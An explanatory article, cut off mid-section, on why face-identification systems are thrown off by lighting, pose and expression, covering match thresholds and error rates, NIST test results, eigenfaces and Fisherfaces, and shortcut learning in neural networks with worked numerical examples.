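# Why face-identification systems respond to lighting, expression and other incidental traits instead of identity

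## How a face-identification system learns and decides

A face-identification system is software that compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use these systems to unlock their phones, border agencies to check travellers against their documents, and police forces to search large photo collections for a suspect. Nearly all current systems use a neural network trained on labelled face photographs, often millions of them. Photographs also record lighting, expression, hairstyle and the effects of the camera, and a network can end up responding to those instead of to the person's identity.

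Incidental traits have made face recognition difficult since the field began. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) quotes a 1966 remark by Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson, who attributed the difficulty to head position, lighting, facial expression and ageing.

Two invented cases show the errors that can follow. A woman sets up face unlock on her phone at midday, facing a window. That night she tries to unlock it in bed, with one lamp to her left and half her face in shadow, and the phone fails to unlock, an error engineers call a false rejection. In an office building, a door camera sits under a harsh ceiling light, and its stored photo of one employee was taken in that same spot. The door opens for a visitor who looks only roughly like him but has the same dark patches under the brow and nose, an error called a false acceptance.

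### From photograph to decision

The woman's night-time photo goes through the same steps as any other. The software first detects the face by finding the rectangle of the picture that contains it. It then aligns the face by locating landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture until they sit at standard positions. Finally, it crops the picture around the face, commonly to a square of 112 by 112 pixels. This removes most of the background but doesn't change the light on her skin.

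The network turns this crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that represents the face in all later comparisons. The phone already holds an embedding from midday, when she enrolled. The stored reference, whether a photo or an embedding, is called the enrolment image. Ideally the embedding would reflect only the identity signal, the part of a face image that depends on who the person is and stays the same from photo to photo. In practice, as Kim and colleagues point out, these networks blend all visible cues, including expression and age, into one list, and it is hard to work out afterwards which cues produced a match.

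To compare two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, most systems use the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when both lists point in the same direction. For example, if each face had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the result, which depends only on direction. If side light turns the woman's embedding away from its midday direction, her score falls, even though she is the same woman.

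In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and counts any score at or above it as a match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, stresses that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. The threshold has no natural value, and scores from different products do not share a scale. In Grother's example, two photographs of John Lennon taken roughly five years apart scored 6803.72 with one algorithm from 2024 and 0.4118 with another from 2025. Both scores count as strong matches, because for each algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave the same photographs 2521, a score that 48 percent of pairs of different people would reach.

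So a threshold means something only in terms of the errors it produces, and there are two rates to watch. A genuine pair is two images of the same person, and an impostor pair is two images of different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above it. Suppose a tester has ten pairs of each kind, with these (made-up) scores:

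- Genuine: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.35
- Impostor: 0.48, 0.39, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03, −0.05

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected (FNMR) | Impostor pairs accepted (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more owners. Suppose the woman in bed scores 0.35 in a genuine pair, and the visitor under the ceiling light scores 0.48 in an impostor pair. Any threshold low enough to accept her also accepts him. Changing the threshold can only trade one error for the other, so getting both cases right requires a different embedding or a different photograph.

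The false match rate (FMR) is also an average over whichever impostor pairs, meaning pairs of different people, the tester included. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, but in a passage that Grother quotes, it warns that a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

So far this section has described one-to-one verification, in which the system checks a person's claimed identity against that person's enrolment image. In one-to-many identification, there is no claim to check, so the system compares the new image with every enrolment image in a gallery, which may hold millions. NIST (2021) splits these searches by threshold. With a threshold above zero, which NIST calls identification in the narrow sense, the system returns only candidates that clear the threshold, and may return nobody. With the threshold at zero, which NIST calls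 investigation, the system returns the top few candidates however poor the matches are, and a human has to review them. Grother notes that when a suspect is not in the gallery, the algorithm's false alarm rate in an investigation is 100 percent and the reviewer is the only safeguard. He cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

Large galleries also need a much stricter threshold. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search against 1.6 million strangers would return at least one false match about 80 percent of the time, if the comparisons were independent. A stricter threshold also causes the system to miss more true matches, and photos taken in unusual light are among the first it misses.

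### What training does

Engineers train a neural network on photographs labeled with the identity of the person shown. DeepFace, the 2014 system that helped bring deep learning into the field, learned from about 4 million images of 4,000 people, according to Kim and colleagues. The engineers add a temporary classifier on top of the network, with one output for each person in the training set. For each photo, the classifier assigns a probability to each of the 4,000 people, and these probabilities add up to 1.

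The cross-entropy loss then measures the network's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct name, so it is small for a confident correct answer (0.11 at a probability of 0.9) and grows as that probability falls (0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01). The training procedure calculates how each adjustable weight in the network affects the loss, changes all the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch of photos. Many later systems use margin losses such as ArcFace, which require the correct name to win by a set gap. FaceNet used the triplet loss, which has no list of names and instead trains the network to place two photos of one person closer together than either is to a photo of somebody else.

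After training, the engineers discard the classifier because it can only answer with one of its 4,000 names, and the traveller at the airport gate is not among them. They keep the layer beneath it, which produces the embedding. They expect the measurements that separate 4,000 people to also separate people the network has never seen. This is reasonable, and the accuracy figures below show that it often works. But the loss depends only on whether the network gives the right name, not on whether it uses bones and skin or lighting to do so.

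The training set and the enrolment images can each be too small or too uniform, and the two problems are easy to confuse. The developer's training set shapes the embedding for every future user, so if its photos are too alike, the whole product is weaker and no user can fix it. The enrolment images belong to the individual user or the agency running the system. A phone owner who enrols again under her bedside lamp may well fix her own false rejections, but this doesn't change the network or help anyone else. Even a very well trained network has trouble if the only enrolment image is dim and blurred. NIST's one-to-one tests build each embedding from one image, so their results reflect the quality of the network and of single photographs, and give little indication of what richer enrolment could do.

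### Nuisance variables, shortcuts and confounding

A nuisance variable is anything that changes the image without changing who is in it, such as lighting, expression, pose, hairstyle, background or camera. Within-person variation is how much the training photos of one person differ from each other, and most of it comes from nuisance variables.

A company might train a network on photographs of its staff, each at their own desk. Anna sits by the window, so every photo of her has bright light from the left. Ben sits under a fluorescent tube. This is a narrow image set, meaning one that shows each person under few conditions, or different people under different conditions. In these pictures, light from the left predicts "Anna" as reliably as her face does. Such a link in the data between a nuisance variable and identity is called confounding.

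If the network comes to rely on the light, it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but fails when conditions change. Confounding in the photographs makes a shortcut possible but doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it. Anyone can check the photographs for confounding before training starts, but finding a shortcut takes an experiment on the trained network, such as testing it on a photograph of Anna under Ben's tube.

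An error in bad light does not prove that a system relies on a shortcut. An under-exposed photo may contain too little of the face for any method to use, and a human examiner might fail on it as well. Real-world error rates, including the figures that follow, do not separate errors caused by shortcuts from errors caused by missing information.

### How often current systems fail

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) is the standard independent test. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers never see. The table below comes from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's results as of October 2026 by Neurotechnology, a vendor whose own algorithm is in the ranking. NIST lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers. The FNMR depends on how strict the threshold is, so each row gives the FMR at which NIST set the threshold.

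| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
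| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Errors are now very rare on good photographs, where the best algorithm wrongly rejects about one genuine mugshot pair in 500. On kiosk photos, the best algorithm wrongly rejects one genuine pair in 30, roughly 17 times the mugshot rate at the same false match rate, and the median algorithm rejects more than one in eight. Error rates also differ greatly between products. Border photos come from webcams at crossing points, sometimes with strong light behind the traveller that darkens the face. The best algorithm wrongly rejects 0.28 percent of genuine border pairs. Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photos, wrongly rejected 1.08 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

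The figures don't show how much of the kiosk problem is due to lighting, because the kiosk pictures have several faults at once. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of NIST's one-to-many results from March 2023, reports that travellers look down at a touchscreen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, that the frame cuts off the heads of tall people, and that ceiling lights leave some faces under-exposed.

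The same 2023 results do show what poor photos do to scores. Searching 1.6 million visa photos with kiosk photos, at a strict threshold, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed the right person in 24.12 percent of searches. With no threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in only 5.10 percent. So in at least 19 percent of searches the right person beat everyone else in the gallery and still scored too low to count. For those travellers the embedding had kept enough identity signal to pick them out, and the rejection came from a score that fell short of a fixed line. (The best algorithm in that test missed 4.77 percent at the threshold, so the gap varies a lot between products.)

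Grother describes a "capture envelope", a range of conditions such as pose, illumination, expression and sharpness within which recognition should succeed. He lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury among the remaining sources of error. The envelope is now wide. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. Other photos of him, including one in shadow and one in full profile, returned the portrait first with a high score, although a few failed. One man's face is only an illustration, but it should temper any idea that a shadow routinely defeats a leading system. Outside the envelope, false matches can also increase. Grother reports that the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) both rise as the head turns away from the camera, and that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against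 a stranger's.

Progress in face recognition has been uneven. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), who works for the vendor ROC, compared the ten best algorithms from the preceding three years with the ten best older ones. Errors had fallen more than threefold on heads turned more than 45 degrees, but only by a factor of about 1.3 on kiosk photos. Mugshot accuracy had barely improved, and Klare wondered whether the remaining errors came from twins, look-alikes, bad photos or mistakes in NIST's labels. He also noted that no ongoing benchmark measured how well vendors match selfies to ID cards, though banks and agencies now ask millions of people for this check, using selfies taken in whatever light they have at home.

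## Why lighting and expression can change an image more than identity does

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of brightness values, commonly running from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a woman who sits perfectly still, and between them someone moves the lamp from one side of her to the other. Each pixel still shows the same bit of skin, but most of the numbers change. For matte skin and a distant lamp, the brightness at each point follows a simple formula:

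brightness = a · L · cos θ

The albedo a is the share of light the skin reflects, L is the strength of the lamp, and θ is the angle between the direction the skin faces and the direction to the lamp. Cos θ falls from 0.94 at 20 degrees to 0.34 at 70 degrees, so moving the lamp can cut a cheek's brightness by almost two thirds. Two people of similar complexion, lit the same way, usually differ much less than that in brightness at the same pixel.

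Invented readings for two people, Maya and Tom, illustrate the effect. Each photo is reduced to two numbers, the brightness of the cheek on the left of the picture and of the cheek on the right.

| Photo | Left cheek | Right cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, lamp on the left | 182 | 62 |
| Maya, lamp on the right | 58 | 178 |
| Tom, lamp on the left | 166 | 46 |
| Tom, lamp on the right | 50 | 170 |

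Maya's two photos differ in brightness by an average of 120 per cheek, while the photos of Maya and Tom with the lamp on the left differ by 16. A program that compared raw brightness would therefore misidentify the left-lit photo of Maya as Tom.

A smile changes the shape of the face but not the lighting. The corners of the mouth move out and up, the cheeks bulge and the eyes narrow, so a pixel that showed lip may now show skin or a tooth. The forehead and the bridge of the nose hardly change, so a smile's effect on the comparison depends on which part of the face the program compares.

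### Measuring the changes one at a time

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) measured these effects in *Face Recognition: The Problem of Compensating for Changes in Illumination Direction*. They photographed 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, lining up each face to the same marks before taking the picture. Each man sat for five photos. One showed him from the front with a neutral expression and light from the left. The other four each differed from it in one way: light from the right, a 34-degree turn of the head, a smile, or a "drastic" expression with eyes closed and mouth open.

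They counted a face as missed if the man's two photos, taken under different conditions, were further apart than his photo and at least one other man's photo taken under the same conditions. This is a strict test, since one look-alike is enough to fail it. It is also the comparison that matters for the phone and the office door, because it sets a genuine pair in different light against an impostor pair in matching light. With raw brightness values and the whole face in view (but not the hair), the results were:

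| What changed between the man's two photos | Faces missed |
|---|---|
| Light from the right instead of the left | 100% |
| Head turned 34 degrees | 100% |
| Smile | 0% |
| Eyes closed and mouth open | 60% |

When the light moved, the program failed on every man, rating the photos of all 24 others in the same light as closer to his than his own photo in the other light. An ordinary smile did not cause this failure when the program compared whole faces, but the program missed 30 percent of the men when it compared only the eyes and 60 percent when it compared only the lower face. In these photos, light and head pose therefore change an image more than identity does, but expression does so only when it is extreme or the program compares just part of the face.

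Engineers already knew that raw brightness was unreliable, and they had standard ways of processing a picture first. An edge map marks where brightness changes abruptly. An intensity derivative records how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A Gabor-like filter, modelled on cells in the visual cortex, responds to light and dark bands of a given width and direction. All of these should help in theory, because when a room brightens evenly, every pixel gains about the same amount and the differences between neighbouring pixels barely change. But moving a lamp changes the shading across the cheek and shifts the edges of the shadows.

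Adini and colleagues tried 107 versions of these methods, with five ways of measuring distance. When the light moved, most versions still missed more than half of the men, and the best missed 20 percent. The best were filters tuned to horizontal features of medium width. They may have done better because the brows, eyes and mouth run horizontally and their edges come from differences in colour, which stay in place when a lamp moves. The test also favoured these filters somewhat, because the lamp moved sideways, which disturbs vertical features more than horizontal ones. An earlier version of the study, by Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994), found that even these representations missed up to 30 percent.

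Choosing the best filter for lighting was not enough. One of the horizontal filters missed 34 percent of the men when they smiled, while raw brightness missed none. When the head turned 34 degrees, all 107 versions missed more than half. The study concluded that no representation it tested was sufficient by itself to handle changes in lighting, viewpoint or expression. Smaller changes did less harm. When the lamp moved only from the left to the centre, the best filters missed 8 percent.

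People did far better. After learning several of these faces, volunteers identified them in new photos more than 97 percent of the time. When the faces were upside down and the lighting was new, they got 89 percent right. An upside-down photo contains the same edges and shadows, so the drop suggests that people handle changes in lighting partly by knowing how upright faces look, not by general-purpose filtering alone.

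### Eigenfaces and the direction of greatest variation

A different approach was to use the photographs to decide what to measure. Turk and Pentland developed the best-known version in *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991). According to Turk's *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* (2013), the work began when the ratings company Arbitron asked for a box on top of the television that would recognise which member of the household was watching.

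The method treats a photo as a list of numbers, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a point in a space with 65,536 dimensions. It subtracts the average face and then applies principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in that space along which the training photos spread out the most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component is also a list of 65,536 numbers and looks like a ghostly face when displayed as a picture, hence the name "eigenface". Turk and Pentland kept seven eigenfaces for a set of 16 people. The program reduces a new photo to seven numbers, one for its position along each eigenface, and picks the stored person whose seven numbers are nearest.

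The weakness is that PCA makes no use of names. Statisticians measure spread as scatter, the sum of squared distances from an average. With x for a photo, μ for the average of all photos, μᵢ for the average of person i's photos and Nᵢ for how many there are, the total scatter is

S_T = Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

and it splits exactly into two parts, S_T = S_B + S_W:

- between-person scatter, S_B = Σ Nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ, summed over the people
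- within-person scatter, S_W = Σ (x − μᵢ)(x − μᵢ)ᵀ, summed over every photo of every person

Each S is a matrix (a table of numbers), and for any direction w of length 1, wᵀSw measures the scatter along w. PCA finds the direction with the most total scatter, regardless of what causes it.

The four photos of Maya and Tom show what can go wrong. Their first principal component is the left cheek minus the right cheek, and the second is the left cheek plus the right cheek. Left minus right is 120 for both people when the lamp is on the left and −120 for both when it is on the right. Left plus right is 244 and 236 for Maya, and 212 and 220 for Tom. Scaled to directions of length 1, the scatter comes out as follows:

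| Direction | Between-person | Within-person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left minus right | 0 | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Left plus right | 288 | 32 | 320 |

The first component accounts for 98.9 percent of the total scatter and depends only on the position of the lamp. A program that kept only this component could determine where the lamp stood but could not tell Maya from Tom, because the difference between them lies entirely in the component it discarded.

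Turk and Pentland's own results seem to conflict with those of Adini and colleagues, whose tests with raw images failed on every face. Turk and Pentland took more than 2,500 images of 16 people and trained their system on one photo of each person. It named the right person in about 96 percent of cases when the lighting varied, 85 percent when the tilt of the head varied, and 64 percent when the size of the head in the picture varied.

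The results probably differed largely because of which photos each test compared. In each of Turk and Pentland's experiments, all 16 stored photos had the same lighting. A change of lighting therefore made a new photo differ from all of them by a similar amount, and the right person's photo could still be the closest match. In the other study, the program failed because strangers' photos had the advantage of matching light. The background also helped Turk and Pentland's program. They write that it was a significant part of the image used to classify the faces, and later experimenters recognised people in some standard face collections from patches of background alone.

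The light still affected the scores. When Turk and Pentland tightened the threshold until the program made no wrong identifications, it rejected 19 percent of the photos as unknown when lighting varied and 60 percent when size varied. Turk later wrote that Eigenfaces could not distinguish changes in imaging conditions, pose, expression and identity from one another, and that it was time to retire the method, even as a baseline.

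### Why lighting is simple in structure

Lighting can change the pixels far more than identity does, but its effects still follow simple rules. In the brightness formula, L · cos θ is a weighted sum of three numbers, the lamp's strength along three axes in space. Three photos of a motionless matte face, taken with the lamp in three suitably different directions, are therefore enough to compute how the face would look under a distant lamp in any other direction. The new image is the sum of the three photos in the right proportions. In mathematical terms, all the photos lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the space of possible images.

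The rule fails in shadow. Where the skin faces away from the lamp, the formula gives a negative brightness, but a real pixel stops at zero (an attached shadow). The nose also blocks light from reaching the cheek (a cast shadow), which the formula leaves out because it treats each point on its own.

A weaker rule survives both kinds of shadow. Light adds up, so a photo with two lamps on equals the sum of the photos with each lamp on alone, provided the camera records brightness in proportion. A stronger lamp just multiplies every value. The set of all possible photos of a motionless object therefore forms a cone, in the geometrical sense that adding or brightening any of its members gives another member. Researchers call it the illumination cone. For matte faces it turns out to be nearly flat in most directions. Basri and Jacobs showed that for a convex matte object, nine dimensions capture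 it accurately, and *Nine Points of Light*, a paper on recognising faces under variable lighting, gives the reason for the number. A matte patch of skin gathers light from the whole half of the surroundings it faces, which blurs away the fine detail of the lighting. What remains is mostly one pattern of uniform light, three that vary slowly across the surroundings and five slightly finer ones, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. (These are the spherical harmonics of degree 0, 1 and 2.)

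The proof assumes distant light, matte skin and a convex shape, meaning one that never casts a shadow on itself. Faces aren't convex, since the nose can cast a shadow on the cheek, and oily skin has highlights. The approximation still holds fairly well in practice. *Nine Points of Light* reports that images stay close to a low-dimensional subspace even with cast shadows, although the subspace needs somewhat more dimensions.

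The nine-dimensional subspace differs from person to person, however, because it depends on the shape and colouring of the face. A program has to get this information from a source such as several photos of the person or a general model of faces. Adini and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Moses and Ullman that no measurement can be unaffected by lighting for every possible object and still tell objects apart. A method for faces therefore has to exploit something particular to faces.

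### Fisherfaces

Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, used the one thing that PCA leaves out, the names on the training photos. Their method builds on a technique that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936 for classifying species. It looks for the direction w that maximises

wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

This is the between-person scatter divided by the within-person scatter. For Maya and Tom, left minus right scores 0 / 28,800 = 0, and left plus right scores 288 / 32 = 9. The ratio is highest for the direction that PCA ranked last.

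A photo has far more pixels than the training set has photos, so the within-person scatter is zero in many directions, and computing Fisher's ratio there would mean dividing by zero. Given N photos of c people, Belhumeur and colleagues therefore first use PCA to reduce the data to N − c dimensions. They then use Fisher's ratio to find at most c − 1 directions, which they call Fisherfaces.

Belhumeur and colleagues also tested a simpler fix that others had suggested: keeping eigenfaces but dropping the first three components, on the theory that these mostly record lighting. For Maya and Tom, dropping the first component would work perfectly. The researchers doubted that real components separate so neatly, and expected that dropping them would also remove some information about identity.

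They used two sets of photos. The first, from a Harvard collection, had 330 images of five people lit from directions up to 75 degrees off the camera's axis. For the second, they photographed 16 people at Yale ten times each, with different lamps and expressions, and with and without glasses. The table gives the percentage of photos each method assigned to the wrong person. "Linear subspace" stores three basis images for each person and relies on the three-dimensional rule for light. "Correlation" compares whole images directly.

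| Method | Harvard: trained on near-frontal light, tested at 45° | Harvard: trained on near-frontal and 75° light, tested at 45° | Yale: inner face | Yale: full face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 33.9 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Eigenfaces | 41.5 | 33.9 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 27.7 | 20.0 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Linear subspace | 9.2 | 1.5 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Fisherfaces | 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

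Dropping the first three components improved Eigenfaces in every test, which supports the idea that the leading eigenfaces capture much of the variation in lighting, but the error rate never came close to that of Fisherfaces. The linear subspace method did almost as well as Fisherfaces when only the lighting changed. On the inner faces from Yale, where people also smiled, winked and looked surprised, it did no better than plain correlation because its three basis images can't represent mouth movement. Fisherfaces handled these expressions because the mouth varies a lot within each person, so maximizing Fisher's ratio gives it little weight and puts more on the nose, cheeks and brow.

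In the Harvard tests, more varied training photos made eigenfaces less accurate when the method used only four components, rather than the ten used in the table. The error at 45 degrees was 47.7 percent after training on near-frontal light, and 75.4 percent after training that also included light from 75 degrees. Guessing among five people gives an error of 80 percent. The error presumably rose because the four components then mostly captured the new lighting. The same photos reduced the error of Fisherfaces, which uses the names to discount such variation, from 4.6 percent to zero.

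These tests were tiny, and Belhumeur and colleagues made no claim about larger collections. The 4.6 percent figure at 45 degrees represents three photos out of 65. The 0.6 percent figure for full faces is especially suspect because those images included the outline of the head and some background. The authors expected much worse results if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied. All of a person's Yale photos came from a single session, so hair could help identify people in a way it couldn't a year later.

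Fisher's ratio includes nothing specific to faces, as a small side experiment showed. Belhumeur and colleagues took 36 photos, half of them of people with glasses, and replaced the names with two labels, "glasses" and "no glasses". The same procedure then detected glasses regardless of whose face it was, with an error rate of 5.3 percent. PCA, at 52.6 percent, did no better than chance. Fisher's method treats variation that tracks the label as signal and suppresses variation among images with the same label as noise.

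These older methods reduce a photo to weighted sums of its pixels, and a formula computes the weights in one step from a few hundred images at most. A current network passes the image through many layers of nonlinear filters, which training adjusts over millions of photos. The error rates above therefore don't apply to it, although its embeddings still retain some trace of the lighting. The aim has changed less than the methods. FaceNet's triplet loss, for instance, serves much the same purpose as Fisher's ratio.

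Fisherfaces can discount lighting only if the training photos include the same person under different lighting, because within-person scatter is calculated from differences between photos of the same person. With only one photo of each person, within-person scatter is zero, so the ratio of between-person to within-person scatter has a zero denominator. Even ten photos of each person don't help the method discount lighting if they were all taken in the same light.

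The problem gets worse if the light differs from person to person. Suppose the training set contains only Maya with the lamp on the left and Tom with the lamp on the right. The scatter along left minus right was entirely within-person before. Now it is entirely between-person and makes up 99 percent of the difference between them. Adding more photos of each in their usual light would not change this. Real collections are seldom so extreme, and Fisherfaces pool the within-person scatter of everyone in the set, so people photographed in many lights might make up for those photographed in one. Belhumeur and colleagues listed as an open question whether the method could still handle lighting if it had seen some people in only one light.

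## How training on a narrow image set rewards the wrong feature

A neural network has the same problem as Fisherfaces if its training photos always show Maya lit from the left and Tom from the right. A network that responds only to the direction of the light can reach the same cross-entropy loss as one that responds only to the face. The triplet loss has the same problem, because the matching light already puts two photos of Maya closer to each other than to a photo of Tom, even if the network measures nothing about her face.

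Engineers usually check a trained network on photos held back from the same collection, but these were taken under the same lamps, so the check can't expose the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) count a rule as a shortcut only if it works on both the training images and held-back images of the same kind. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the location. Nothing in the pictures could have shown that people wanted the shape. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once location no longer went with shape, because it had learned the location.

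A medical case is closer to the face problem. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### A worked example with two cues

The following example is invented, and it is small enough to solve exactly. A program has to name photos of two people, A and B, who appear equally often. It has two measurements of each photo:

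- an identity cue z, which averages +1 for A and −1 for B
- a lighting cue u, which averages +3 when the light comes from the left and −3 when it comes from the right

The two cues vary independently, each following a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of 1. In the training photos, the light always comes from the left for A and from the right for B.

The best possible rule adds up the evidence from each cue, measured as the logarithm of how much likelier the reading is for A than for B. For bell curves of this width, the evidence from z is [(z + 1)² − (z − 1)²] / 2 = 2z, and the evidence from u is [(u + 3)² − (u − 3)²] / 2 = 6u. So

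score = 2z + 6u

and the program answers "A" when the score is positive. A typical photo of A scores 2 + 18 = 20. Scores vary around that with a standard deviation of √(4 + 36) ≈ 6.3, so only 0.08 percent of the photos fall on the wrong side of zero. If someone now swaps the lamps, a typical photo of A scores 2 − 18 = −16, and the program gets 99.4 percent of photos wrong.

The program would have had an error of 0.13 percent using the light alone and 16 percent using the identity cue alone, so the face contributes almost nothing to the training result. More photos taken under the same arrangement would only help estimate the weights 2 and 6 more precisely. The program hasn't overfitted, and it couldn't do better judged by its training photos.

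A network reaches these weights gradually, and learning the lighting cue early leaves it little reason to learn more about the face. With cross-entropy, each photo changes a cue's weight in proportion to the cue's value times 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives to the correct name. At the start both weights are zero and p is 0.5, so the average change is 0.5 for the identity weight and 1.5 for the lighting weight. After one full step the score is 0.5z + 1.5u. A typical photo of A now scores 5, which gives a p of 99.3 percent and reduces 1 − p from 0.5 to 0.007. If the network had seen only the identity cue, 1 − p would still be 0.38, and later photos would change the identity weight much more. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

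### A few exceptions

If 5 percent of each person's photos are lit from the other side, light from the left no longer proves that the photo shows A. It gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favor of A. Under the best possible rule, the evidence from u therefore levels off at log 19 ≈ 2.9, however clear the lighting is, while the evidence from z is still 2z.

| Photos in the other light | Errors on the training mix | Errors in usual light | Errors in unusual light | Errors if both lights are equally common in use |
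|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 99.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.7% | 68% | 34% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.5% | 38% | 21% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

When 5 percent of the photos are exceptions, the program still misidentifies two thirds of the photos in unusual light. This is because a typical face reading gives odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 for the right person, while the light gives odds of 19 to 1 for the wrong one. The face outweighs the light in the typical case only once exceptions make up about 12 percent of the photos.

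The second column shows the opposite trend. As the training photos become more varied, the error on photos like the original training photos rises from 0.08 to 16 percent, because the program loses a cue that worked well there. An engineer who judged the four versions by that column would choose the first, which is useless once the lamps move. The ranking reverses in the last column, which applies to a door or phone used in both kinds of light.

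These figures assume a weak identity cue. If z averaged +3 and −3, as strong as the light, then 5 percent exceptions would reduce the error in unusual light to about 0.6 percent. Networks often don't find the best possible rule, so a few exceptions may not be enough in practice, even though a clear photo of a face normally carries far more identity signal than the weak cue assumed here.

### When the face alone would have been enough

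Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a case where the right cue is always reliable. Each of their artificial examples consisted of 300 numbers. One number always gave the correct label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90 percent of the training examples, but its values were ten times larger. The other 298 were random noise. The best possible rule uses only the number that always gives the correct label.

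A linear model, the simplest kind, learned to classify all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it scored below 40 percent, worse than a coin toss, on a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. Its accuracy was about 90 percent on the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30 percent on the others.

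Training favours the shortcut because it keeps increasing the margin, the size of the score in favour of the correct label, as cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. When a linear rule can separate the classes completely, training is known to end at the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it does as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect cue. The shortcut misleads on a tenth of the examples, and the model fits those through their noise, in effect memorising each one. For faces, this would mean that the network learned Maya's few photos in Tom's light from accidental details, such as a crease in her collar, and never had to connect them with her other photos.

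Puli and colleagues proposed losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a target, which pushes all the margins towards one value. This favours the perfect cue because it can give every example the same margin, unlike the shortcut. They proved that in their linear setting, a rule with equal margins uses only the perfect cue, provided there are more examples than measurements.

Later work supports part of this account. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the preference for a shortcut can persist when the loss controls the margins, so the margin can't be the only major cause. Their analysis sorts the training images into groups, such as "usual light" and "unusual light". For a linear network trained with squared error, when the group averages point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a group's feature is

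weight = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the images, m is the distance of its average from zero, and σ² is the spread inside the groups. Take m = 1 and groups that hold 90 and 10 percent of the images. With a spread of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large group has about five times the influence. With a spread of 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.91, almost equal. By this formula, extra random variation inside each group does nothing to correct the imbalance and can increase it. Moving photos from the large group to the small one does correct it.

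### Which cue a network comes to rely on

In the two-cue example, the light predicted the label better than the face did. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the example combines: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training set, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying it, noise included, by a constant. This adds no information, so it would not change the predictions of the best possible rule.

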